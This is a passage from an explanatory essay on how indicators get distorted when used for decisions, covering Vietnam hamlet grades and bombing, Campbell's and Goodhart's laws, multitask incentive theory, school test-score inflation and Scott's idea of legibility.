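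The computer's calculation also required the probability of each answer in a very secure hamlet, a fairly secure one and so on. For at least one group of questions, the designers asked officers in the field to estimate these probabilities. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. The results were close to the arbitrary values that Yankelovich warned about in his second step, although large changes in the score did track changes in security.

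### Bombing by the rounded grade

The air force used the grade as one factor in planning its weekly bombing missions. Because of the rounding, hamlets in almost identical conditions could get different grades and therefore different amounts of bombing, which created a natural experiment. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below and just above a rounding threshold. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for the hamlets just below, compared with an average share of 28%.

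The researchers estimated the strikes' effect on later outcomes, such as guerrilla activity, by dividing the difference in each outcome at the threshold by the difference in strikes there. The table scales these estimates to show the effect of the average amount of bombing up to the US withdrawal, compared with no bombing.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated change from bombing |
|---|---|---|
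| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |

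Bombing a hamlet strengthened the insurgency it was meant to weaken. It also lowered the hamlet's next grade, which made further bombing more likely. Planners who saw the lower grade could not easily tell that their own strikes had helped cause it.

The comparison holds up well against the obvious objections. Hamlets on either side of the thresholds had been similar beforehand. During a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but planners did not receive them, hamlets just below a threshold were not bombed more than those just above it. The grade had no detectable immediate effect on where ground troops operated. Advisers could have misreported what happened after a strike, but military records and opinion surveys showed effects in the same direction.

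The size of the effects is much less certain. The standard error for the guerrilla squads implies a 95% range of roughly 5 to 49 points. Taken literally, the estimate for the political organisation means that it would hardly have existed in these hamlets without bombing, which is hard to believe. The results also apply only to places that planners bombed because of a low grade, not to targets on which they had detailed intelligence.

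Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets just on either side of the boundary between a Marine region and an Army region. The Marines stressed living among villagers and helping them, while the Army relied on firepower. Hamlets on the Marine side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there had more favourable views of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first, because the two services may have differed in other ways.

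### Which failures better data could have fixed

The best evidence of omission is that in 1966 the command's reports did not cover what villagers thought of either side. In a popular story, Edward Lansdale, a counterinsurgency specialist, tells McNamara that his list of factors lacks an "x-factor", the feelings of the Vietnamese people, and McNamara drops it because nobody can measure it. The story has no firm source from the time and should not be used as evidence. Lansdale's complaint about a "bookkeeper's mentality" is better sourced. After the war he argued that the large number of figures had led commanders towards attrition and away from pacification. Villagers' opinions could also be measured, since from March 1970 Vietnamese interviewers surveyed them in six randomly chosen hamlets per province each month.

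The command also neglected pacification for reasons that had little to do with missing numbers. It tracked the population in secure areas and kept to its strategy even after reporting a gain of only 0.1% in June 1966. That year, an Army study and two Marine generals argued that the war would be decided in the villages. Westmoreland considered the Marines' approach and replied that it needed too many troops and left the enemy's large units free to strike. He may have been wrong, but he gave reasons for putting pacification second and did not assume it was unimportant because he couldn't count it. The McNamara fallacy describes field officers better, since they had few figures to show for pacification and little time to produce any.

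The body counts, the upward bias in the hamlet grades and the estimates of enemy strength are all examples of corrupted reporting. Independent counters could have helped, especially if their figures had played no part in promotions. With honest totals, Westmoreland's superiors would have seen sooner how far away the crossover point was.

Accurate figures would not have made attrition work, though, because the enemy would still have chosen when to fight. A more precise hamlet grade would have directed bombs to insecure hamlets more reliably, and if Dell and Querubin are right, the bombing would have strengthened the insurgency there. An AI lab could make the same mistake with a perfectly accurate benchmark if the method it was improving could never work on more capable models. In Vietnam, much of the evidence against the bombing was already on the command's computer tapes, but using it would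 have meant comparing similar hamlets that had and had not been bombed to see whether bombing worked at all.

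## Campbell's law and why effort moves to what is rewarded

Donald Campbell, the social psychologist behind Campbell's law, wanted governments to make the kind of comparison that nobody made for the bombed hamlets. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) recommends regression-discontinuity designs, which Dell and Querubin later used on the hamlet grades. Campbell also wanted programmes to choose applicants by lottery more often, so that evaluators could compare those who got in with those who didn't. He complained that administrators felt they were "playing God" when they drew lots, but not when they relied on their own "incompetent and partisan judgement".

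In the same paper, Campbell describes two "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)" about quantitative indicators that people use to make decisions about society. The first is that heavier use makes an indicator "more subject" to "corruption pressures", so it becomes a worse guide to what is going on. The second is that heavier use also makes the indicator more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

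Either kind of damage can occur without the other. If a clerk adds ten imaginary cases to a monthly total, the total is wrong but the office works as it did before. If the staff turn away difficult cases to get through more easy ones, the office serves people worse even though the total is accurate.

Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal". He found the purely qualitative methods others had proposed unpersuasive, and wanted evaluators to collect the opinions of staff, clients and observers alongside the figures. If the two disagreed, he thought evaluators should distrust the figures until they understood why.

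### False records, false confessions and leaked answers

Drawing on research by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell describes how some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they had solved. Police could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only once they had solved the case, and outsiders could hardly check because there was no independent record of complaints. Suppose a department solves 20 of 100 burglaries, a clearance rate of 20%. If it leaves 20 of the unsolved burglaries unrecorded, the rate rises to 25%, even though it has solved no more burglaries.

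False confessions did more harm. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. If so, the police were closing cases while the real culprits were still free, and the burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the most lenient treatment. Pressure to raise the clearance rate had begun to affect sentencing, which the rate was never supposed to influence.

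In Texarkana, private contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction to teach children who had fallen behind at school. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's achievement test score rose. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test, so they had done what they were hired to do.

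A test can show general ability because it samples a skill. A pupil who can answer 40 questions drawn from thousands can probably answer most of the rest, unless a teacher has supplied those 40 answers. Campbell accepted that achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence. He noted that people still disagreed about coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests. Such coaching is harder to judge because it may teach some of the skill.

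He had also heard rumours of ways to show gains without teaching anything. A programme could give the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later scores looked like progress. It could also admit only the children with the lowest scores, some of whom would have had a bad day and would do better on a second test anyway.

### Accurate numbers and worse work

Campbell describes an employment office where the staff changed how they worked to suit the measure used to rate them. When supervisors rated them by how many cases they handled, they rushed interviews and made poor placements. Rating them by how many people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the easiest applicants and neglect those who most needed help, which Campbell calls "creaming". Even if the records were accurate, the number of placements could overstate what the office had achieved, since some of the easy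 applicants might have found work without it.

Soviet factories had a similar problem. Planners could measure a factory's output by total value, weight or number of items, and Campbell says these figures were useful until they became official goals. Under a value target, a factory would make a single product to avoid stopping to retool. A nail factory would make its largest nails if the target was weight and its smallest if the target was number. As a result, factories made too many goods that nobody needed and too few that people did.

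If these reports are accurate, they are better evidence than the police stories, because the distortion changed when the target changed. Lazy staff or bad managers might explain poor work in general, but not why the nails were large under one target and small under another.

Campbell compared votes and census counts in Chicago to isolate the effect of using a number to make decisions. Elaborate precautions protected the voting, while the census had only a few, which were easy to evade. Yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had not used the census for decisions until recently. For decades they had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census.

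This is weak evidence because it comes from one city and compares how much people trusted the two figures rather than how wrong they were. Campbell mentions that the census missed some young Black men, which can happen without anyone cheating. Losing candidates also have a reason to look for election fraud and publicise it, so people may hear more about false votes than about false census returns.

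Campbell's own paper also contains an apparent exception to the law, the cost-of-living index. He names it as an indicator that already had an established role in decisions, but a few pages later lists it among those that seem "relatively immune to distortion". One likely reason is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the index, whereas a police department records the crime complaints it is judged by. The law may therefore depend on whether the people under pressure can influence the number, a condition that Campbell's wording leaves out. Making a number easier to verify is not enough to prevent corruption, since the body count, by Campbell's account, began as an attempt to replace unbelievable casualty estimates with verifiable ones.

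Campbell's examples can't show how common the problem is, because he mostly chose cases where someone had noticed something going wrong. He also didn't measure whether more pressure produces more corruption, as "the more" implies. The examples do show several ways corruption can happen, and those that leave the records accurate are the hardest to detect by auditing.

### Goodhart's law and the money supply

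Campbell's law and Goodhart's law address different problems, though people often treat them as the same idea. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about cases where the figures could be accurate but a relationship between them broke down.

Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that he joined the Bank of England in 1968 and helped estimate how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, and the Bank used this finding to argue that it could stop controlling bank lending directly and rely on interest rates instead. It changed its policy in 1971.

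In 1972 and 1973 broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the estimates implied. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart thinks much of the excess growth came from the new policy, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. The competition became so strong that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, continued to behave as expected.

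Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries at the time, and the measure that the central bank had chosen almost always broke down worst. Goodhart joked about this at a conference in Sydney in 1975. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account of the phrase, he recalls saying that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and he calls this a "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

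Luck could explain only part of the pattern. Central banks tended to choose the measure whose relationship with incomes had been most stable, and a relationship chosen that way will often be less stable later. But this would only make the chosen measure more like the others, and it ended up worse than them. The British case is also less clear than the law suggests. Goodhart acknowledges that broad money surged and fell before inflation did, which convinced most British monetarists that broad money was the right measure to watch after all.

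Campbell seems to have noticed the general problem first. He presented a version of his paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before the Sydney conference. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, cites Jeff Rodamar's work on the two laws and says that Goodhart reached the idea later and independently.

The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, takes it from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin had already reformulated Goodhart's remark, and Strathern made it popular.

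Strathern's version is easier to remember but loses a good deal. It is about the measure itself, while Goodhart's remark was about a relationship that a government tries to exploit, such as the one between money and income. It also makes the failure sound complete, whereas Campbell expected it to grow as the measure was used more, and it omits his warning about damage to the work being measured.

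*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which pursuing a proxy can fail. In the regressional variant, the proxy contains some error, so the highest scores partly reflect lucky errors. In the extremal variant, very high scores occur in conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the manager's intervention breaks the relationship, for example by changing a score directly. In the adversarial variant, other people with their own goals exploit the proxy. The paper places Campbell's law in this last category. Because the first three variants don't require conflicting goals, a lab could get misleading scores even if all its researchers were honest and wanted what the lab wanted.

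How much harm the errors do depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a score is the sum of a method's true quality and an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A method that scores 10 points above average will then be about 5 points better than average. The score exaggerates the method's advantage, but choosing the highest-scoring method is still the best policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this policy can fail when huge errors are much more common than huge differences in quality. Among the top scores, quality then tends to fall as the score rises.

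Goodhart later studied a problem closer to Campbell's. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who manipulate, at a known cost, the data a formula uses to make predictions.

### Two tasks and one bonus

Rewards can also draw effort away from valuable work even when the measure is exact and everyone is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how, beginning with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared this would leave less time for curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper's formal example is a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail.

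The contractor receives a fixed wage plus a possible bonus for the measured task. The main result rests on four assumptions:

- Both tasks draw on the same pool of effort, and the contractor cares only about the total, not how it is divided.
- The contractor will do a certain amount of work for the fixed wage alone, because work is not unpleasant up to a point, and will divide it as the homeowner asks.
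- The homeowner has no measure at all of the effort that goes into the unmeasured task.
- The unmeasured task is essential, so the job is worth nothing if the contractor neglects it completely.

Now suppose the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one increases the contractor's bonus without adding work. The same is true of every hour, so the contractor moves them all and the job becomes worthless. A penalty on the measured task would be no better, because the contractor would avoid that task and do less work overall. With neither a bonus nor a penalty, the contractor does as much work as they would voluntarily and divides it as asked. The fixed wage is therefore best, and measuring punctuality more accurately would not change this.

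Few professionals would abandon half their job for a tiny bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, in which the worker gives up only some unmeasured work. If the measure is exact and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus for one more hour of measured work is

bonus = *A* − *d* × *B*

where *A* is the value of that hour to the employer, *B* is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and *d* is the number of unmeasured hours the worker gives up for each extra measured hour. Suppose *A* is $100 and *B* is $80. If the worker gives up nothing, the best bonus is $100. If each extra measured hour costs half an hour of unmeasured work, it falls to $60. Errors in the measure reduce it further when the worker dislikes risk.

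The best bonus can also be more than $100. This happens when doing one task makes the other easier, which makes *d* negative. It could happen in alignment research if, for example, running an honesty benchmark helped researchers understand deception the benchmark doesn't cover. Whether a reward does harm therefore depends partly on whether the two kinds of work compete for time or support each other.

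Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for the model in real contracts. Home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation: homeowners often change the design, which would cancel such a clause. They also cite studies of electronics companies, which were more likely to employ their own salespeople when individual sales were hard to measure. These patterns fit the model, but they only show what employers chose to pay for, so they leave open how workers then spent their time.

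Based on their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend that employers separate the tasks where they can, putting the easily measured ones in one job, with strong incentives, and the others in a different job. A lab might give the scored experiments to AI agents and leave the open-ended questions to people. That would protect people's time for those questions, but the two kinds of work would still compete if the manager kept moving computing power to the group whose score was rising.

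### A researcher with 100 hours

Suppose a researcher has 100 hours to divide between measured work, such as raising a benchmark score, and unmeasured work, such as finding out whether the benchmark still tests the right thing. The value of the work is the square root of the product of the measured and unmeasured hours. The manager's indicator is the number of measured hours.

| Measured hours (the indicator) | Unmeasured hours | Value of the work |
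|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

An even split gives the highest value, 50. If a bonus leads the researcher to spend 90 hours on measured work, the indicator rises from 50 to 90 while the value falls to 30. The researcher has not lied or worked less. With the same 90/10 split, the researcher would have to work about 167 hours to bring the value back to 50.

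Most of the loss comes from the last hours moved. Moving the first 10 hours away from an even split reduces value by about 1 point, but moving the last 10 reduces it by 30. A manager who introduced a small bonus and looked carefully for harm would probably find none, and might then wrongly conclude that a larger bonus was safe.

The bonus would have helped if the researcher had been neglecting measured work. Going from 20 measured hours to 50 raises both the indicator and the value, but going from 20 to 80 quadruples the indicator and leaves the value unchanged. The manager therefore can't tell from a rising indicator whether the work has improved.

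The example also depends on multiplying the hours, which makes each kind of work worthless without the other. If the value were the average of the two amounts, every way of dividing 100 hours would be worth 50, and moving effort to the measured work would do no harm. So people who think scored experiments are useful on their own have less reason to worry about such a shift than people who think the experiments are useful only if someone also works out what the scores mean.

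## High-stakes school testing

American schools often have a second measure that nobody has much reason to raise, which the manager in the last example lacked. State tests can decide whether pupils graduate and whether their schools face sanctions. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme, tests samples of pupils in maths and reading, with no consequences for them or their teachers. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools per state for each subject and grade. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and class teachers don't give the test, so it would be difficult to prepare a class for it.

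Schools provide the best quantitative test of Campbell's law. Score inflation is the part of a gain on a rewarded test that exceeds the gain in the skill the test samples. Researchers estimate it by comparing gains on the rewarded test with gains on an audit test, a second test of the same skill that carries no reward. To put both on one scale, they divide each change in the average score by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary.

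Suppose, with invented figures, that scores on a state's test rise by 0.30 SD over four years while NAEP scores rise by 0.10 SD. The estimated inflation is 0.20 SD, or two-thirds of the reported gain. The average pupil seems to have moved from the 50th percentile of the original scores to the 62nd on the state test, but only to the 54th on NAEP.

This calculation assumes that pupils try about equally hard on the audit test each time, but not that they try as hard as they do on the state test. If indifference lowers their NAEP scores by 0.2 SD in both years, the gain is unaffected. A more troublesome assumption is that both tests sample the same skill. Some of the gap could be real learning of things that the state teaches and NAEP doesn't cover.

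### Giving pupils the old test again

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports an early audit in a large, poor urban district that the researchers agreed not to name. Another district had pulled out weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. The participating district used one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers brought back Test C and gave it to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

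The results are in grade equivalents, which express a score as a school year and month. The national average for the spring of third grade is 3.7. In maths, the district's median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C, fell to 3.7 when Test B arrived, and had climbed back to about 4.3 by 1990. Some of the initial fall came from Test B's newer and harder national norms. The district's results showed three years of recovery, but the median school now scored only 3.83 on Test C.

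The researchers also gave other samples a test they had written and a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kinds. The table shows the differences in months of schooling.

| Comparison | Maths | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C in 1990 against Test C in 1986, median school | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Test C against Test B in 1990, same pupils | −7 | 0 | −2 |
| Researchers' own test against Test B, same pupils | −7 | −3 | not tested |
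| Parallel form against Test B, same pupils | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The parallel form helps to rule out two explanations: that pupils didn't try on the researchers' tests, and that teachers had taught the exact questions on Test B. Either should have lowered scores on the parallel form, but they hardly changed. Practice from the district's own testing a few weeks earlier could have hidden a small drop, and only about 135 pupils took this form in each subject. Still, these pupils seem to have learned to answer the kinds of questions on Test B, and much of that ability didn't carry over to other maths tests.

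The reading results are less consistent. Pupils did as well on Test C as on Test B, but worse on the researchers' test. That test had open-ended questions, which are harder, although the researchers had adjusted for this using pupils in two other districts. Reading scores on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Koretz and Sheila Barron later found larger gaps in Kentucky. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state's test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years in the early 1990s, while NAEP scores did not improve. In maths, gains on the state test were roughly four times those on NAEP.

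### The "Texas miracle"

Pupils in Texas had to pass a statewide test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school. The results also affected how the state judged teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) came out two weeks before the presidential election in which the state's governor, George W. Bush, was a candidate. It compared TAAS scores with NAEP scores.

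Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 SD in reading on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on TAAS, but pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP. The NAEP gain was therefore a little over 40% of the TAAS gain for white pupils, and roughly a third for the group with the largest TAAS gain. Texas did best in fourth-grade maths, where its NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 SD clearly exceeded the national trend, although its TAAS gains were much larger. The maths comparison is weaker because the NAEP results cover 1992–96 and the TAAS results cover 1994–98.

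The two tests also gave different results on inequality. On NAEP, the gap between Black and white fourth-graders in reading was about one SD in 1998 and had grown slightly since 1994. On TAAS, it was about half that size and shrinking fast. One reason may be that some pupils were already answering almost every TAAS question correctly and had little room to improve. This ceiling would narrow the gap without any misconduct, but it can't explain the large rise in TAAS scores, because it limits gains.

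Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. The correlations between schools' TAAS scores and their scores on the three tests were only −0.07 to 0.21, so a school's TAAS average was almost no help in predicting how its pupils did on them. The schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

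Other researchers had praised Texas on the basis of NAEP itself. Grissmer and Flanagan, in *Exploring Rapid Achievement Gains in North Carolina and Texas*, found that the two states had made larger combined gains in maths and reading than any others between 1992 and 1996. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes a direct conflict between Klein's paper and another study by Grissmer, which the RAND Corporation released within months of each other. Texan pupils could have learned more than pupils elsewhere even if TAAS exaggerated their gains, so the disagreement is about how far Texas outpaced the country. When Klein and colleagues compared fourth-graders in 1992 with eighth-graders four years later, white Texans had gained 56 points in maths against 54 nationally, and Black and Hispanic Texans had done no better than the national average for their groups.

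Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. Across four of them, two-year gains on the state test exceeded gains on the national test, NAEP, by an average of 0.08 SD. Jacob then compared the Texas test, TAAS, with NAEP question by question to see whether differences in skills and formats could explain the gap. They could for fourth-graders, whose gains may therefore have been real but limited to the skills and question types that TAAS emphasised. Among eighth-graders, these differences left some of the excess gain unexplained.

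### Drilling, the pass mark and cheating

Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak studied how predictable maths and English tests were in three states. Year after year, a few skills in each state's curriculum accounted for a large share of the points, while other skills were not tested at all. Pupils did better on questions about skills that had taken up more of the test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them. Teachers might also have stressed those skills because they were important, regardless of the test. The seven-month gap in maths in Koretz's district is the best indication of how much drilling can add, because the parallel form makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation.

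Schools can also concentrate on pupils near the pass mark. If a state counts only the share of pupils who score at least 60, raising one pupil from 58 to 60 improves the school's result, but raising another from 20 to 50 does not. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this effect in Chicago after the city's reforms of 1996 and after the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, which required annual tests and penalised schools that missed their targets. Pupils in the middle of the range scored roughly a tenth of a standard deviation higher than similar pupils had before, while the lowest scorers gained little or nothing. The middle group may well have learned more, but the targets distorted how schools divided their teaching among pupils, and average scores on an audit test would not show that.

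Some teachers also cheated. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils gave the same suspicious run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that it became more common when incentives grew stronger. When the city retested some of the suspected classes under controlled conditions, their scores fell sharply.

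Cheating on that scale is serious, but it can't explain much of the city's improvement. By 2000, Chicago's reading scores were about 0.2 SD higher than earlier trends predicted, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. If cheating in 5% of classes accounted for the whole gain, scores in those classes would have needed to rise by an average of 4 SD, which is absurd. Even if 15% of classes had cheated, their scores would have needed to rise by an average of about 1.3 SD.

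### Is poor security the real cause?

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that lax security causes score inflation whatever the stakes. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician, discovered that every state was reporting above-average results on national elementary school tests. Districts bought these tests off the shelf and gave them without outside supervision. Staff could look at the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same version for years and score the tests themselves. Phelps points out that only one of the tests in Cannell's reports carried direct, state-imposed consequences for pupils, teachers or schools.

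Part of this dispute is over the definition of "high stakes". The researchers whom Phelps criticises defined it to include newspaper coverage, and Phelps accepts that administrators used the scores to advertise their own performance. Cannell's evidence therefore shows that reputation can be enough of an incentive to inflate scores. It is a bigger problem for the idea that stronger formal stakes cause more inflation, because Phelps found that states with low achievement had the most inflation on these tests, whether or not they also ran a high-stakes programme.

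Poor security explains the other findings less well. In Koretz's district, pupils did just as well on questions they hadn't seen, so altered answer sheets or leaked questions are unlikely to have produced the high scores. Phelps can fairly object that nobody outside the project can check a study of an unnamed district using unnamed tests. Texas published the questions after each test and wrote new ones for the next year, so schools could have benefited from the similarity between new and old questions but not from keeping an old version. But teachers gave TAAS to their own classes, which left room for cheating.

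Weak security and pressure may also combine to cause cheating. A teacher left unsupervised with a stack of answer sheets has the opportunity to cheat, and the threat of school closure gives them a motive. Weak security alone does not easily explain why cheating in Chicago increased when incentives changed.

Nonpartisan Education Review, the journal that published Phelps's article, makes the stronger objection that audit studies don't control for differences in what the tests cover or how schools give them. According to the journal, the standards common to both tests in one Texas comparison accounted for only 61% of the questions. Jacob's results for fourth-graders support this objection, since differences in skills and format explained the gap, but the results for eighth-graders don't.

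Critics also say that scores on tests without stakes are too unreliable to serve as a check. Constant low effort would lower scores every year without changing the trend. Random error can make any one comparison misleading, but it is as likely to make NAEP gains look too large as too small, so it can't explain why state gains are larger on average across many states and years.

### Learning that showed up on the national test

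An audit test can also reveal real improvement. Thomas Dee and Jacob used NAEP to estimate the effect of No Child Left Behind. Some states penalised schools for poor results before 2002, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared how far scores departed from their earlier trends in these states and in the others.

By 2007 No Child Left Behind had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 SD, enough to move an average pupil to the 59th percentile. Eighth-grade maths scores also showed some improvement, mainly among groups that had been doing badly. Dee and Jacob found no evidence of an effect on reading in either grade. The maths gains appeared on NAEP, a separate national test, so coaching for the state tests can't easily explain them.

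The estimate assumes that nothing else around 2002 affected the two groups of states differently. If states with existing penalties also responded to the new law, the true effect was larger. NAEP maths scores don't measure what pupils lost outside maths. In later work with Nathaniel Schwartz, Dee and Jacob found that the law had shifted teaching time towards maths and reading, the subjects it rewarded, as the multitask model would predict.

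Other researchers disagreed about the law's effects. In Education Next, Dee and Jacob cite Bruce Fuller and colleagues, who concluded from fourth-graders' NAEP scores that progress slowed after the law took effect. But a national slowdown could have had other causes, and scores might have been lower without the law. Dee and Jacob's comparison between states deals with that problem better. They also cite Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb, who found that NAEP maths scores grew faster between 1996 and 2000 in states with stronger accountability systems. *Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* compared the strictness of each state's system in 2003 with its NAEP results in 2003 and 2005, and found no consistent pattern across grades and subjects. Accountability seems to have helped some pupils learn maths, but the evidence doesn't show that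 making it stricter would help more.

### State and national trends since 2009

Much of the evidence on score inflation comes from a few states and predates 2005. Reardon and colleagues updated it with 628 pairs of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024. They left out 2019–2022 because of the pandemic and used only periods when the state hadn't changed its test or pass marks. They also separated real differences between states from measurement error in each test.

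State trends exceeded NAEP trends by an average of about 0.05 SD every two years, down from 0.08 SD in the earlier studies. This gap was large relative to the changes in scores. In an average two-year period, state scores rose by 0.046 SD while NAEP scores fell by 0.005 SD, so none of the average state gain appeared on NAEP. If the gap grew by 0.05 SD every two years, it would reach 0.25 SD after ten years, about the size of the maths gain that Dee and Jacob attribute to No Child Left Behind.

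NAEP is a less precise check than it appears. Because it tests only samples of students, the typical error in a state's two-year change is about 0.047 SD, almost as large as the average gap. If a state's own test rises 0.05 SD faster than NAEP over two years, the state can't tell whether its scores are inflated. The Texas gaps, however, were several times larger than this error.

State tests still contain useful information. Allowing for error in how states link one year's test to the next, the correlation between state and NAEP trends is between 0.74 and 0.83. States whose own scores rise fastest therefore tend to improve on NAEP too. The researchers use this to estimate a state's true change on NAEP from its own test. With their averages for 2015 to 2024, the calculation is approximately

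expected NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.26 × (state change − 0.029)

When a state reports a gain of 0.10 SD, the expected change on NAEP is about zero. Inflation accounts for only part of this gap; linking errors and differences in content also contribute. The typical error in estimating the NAEP change this way is 0.033 SD, which is smaller than the error in NAEP's own figure. An inflated indicator can therefore be a good guide to who is improving, as long as an audit test is available to work out the correction.

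Reardon and colleagues don't say how much of the gap is score inflation. Some of it could come from pupils learning material in their state's curriculum that NAEP doesn't test. The gap was only 0.009 SD in 2011–13, compared with 0.068 SD in the two years before. It is slightly larger in reading than in maths, the reverse of what Koretz and colleagues expected and found in their district, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

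The evidence shows more clearly what makes distortion possible than how it grows with pressure. Gains carried over poorly to other tests when teachers could predict the questions, and Chicago's lowest scorers missed out on gains when schools were judged by pass rates. Campbell's wording implies that lower stakes should bring less distortion. At the end of 2015, Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that gave states much more freedom over how to treat failing schools, yet the average gap since then, 0.047 SD, is almost the same as for the whole period. This comparison is rough, because many states kept strong penalties and many had recently changed their tests. None of these audit comparisons varied the stakes while keeping the exam and its security the same, so they can't show how much the gap would shrink if the stakes were removed.

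## Legibility and the remaking of work so that managers can read it

Teachers in Texas adapted their lessons to a test written by others. Administrators sometimes go further and rearrange the work itself to fit their records. The political scientist James C. Scott studied such cases in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which popularized the term "legibility" for what these administrators wanted.

People who know a place need different information from people who govern it from a distance. In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott explains that local names suit "knowledgeable locals", while official names have to guide a "stranger" who deals with many places. One of his examples is a Connecticut road that people in Guilford call the Durham Road and people in Durham call the Guilford Road, so residents know from the name where it leads. A repair crew from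 elsewhere needs a single name, and the state calls it Route 77.

Scott was more interested in officials who change what they are trying to describe than in those who only label it. Numbering a road, for example, leaves the road unchanged, and residents can keep the old names. As Levy points out in *Letters Department* (2010), Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping the world "to make it more knowable", and often end up knowing much of what they need to administer it. They eliminate what their records leave out, whereas a manager who commits the McNamara fallacy only ignores it.

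### From a forest to a timber ledger

In the late 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and therefore how much revenue, their forests would yield each year. Scott describes one way they estimated it:

1. Assistants walked through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered the right nail into every tree.
2. They counted the nails they had left and subtracted these from the number they had started with, which gave the number of trees of each size.
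3. Foresters multiplied each number by the volume of wood in a standard tree of that size and added up the results.
4. They scaled the total up to the whole forest and used tables of expected growth to decide how much to cut each year.

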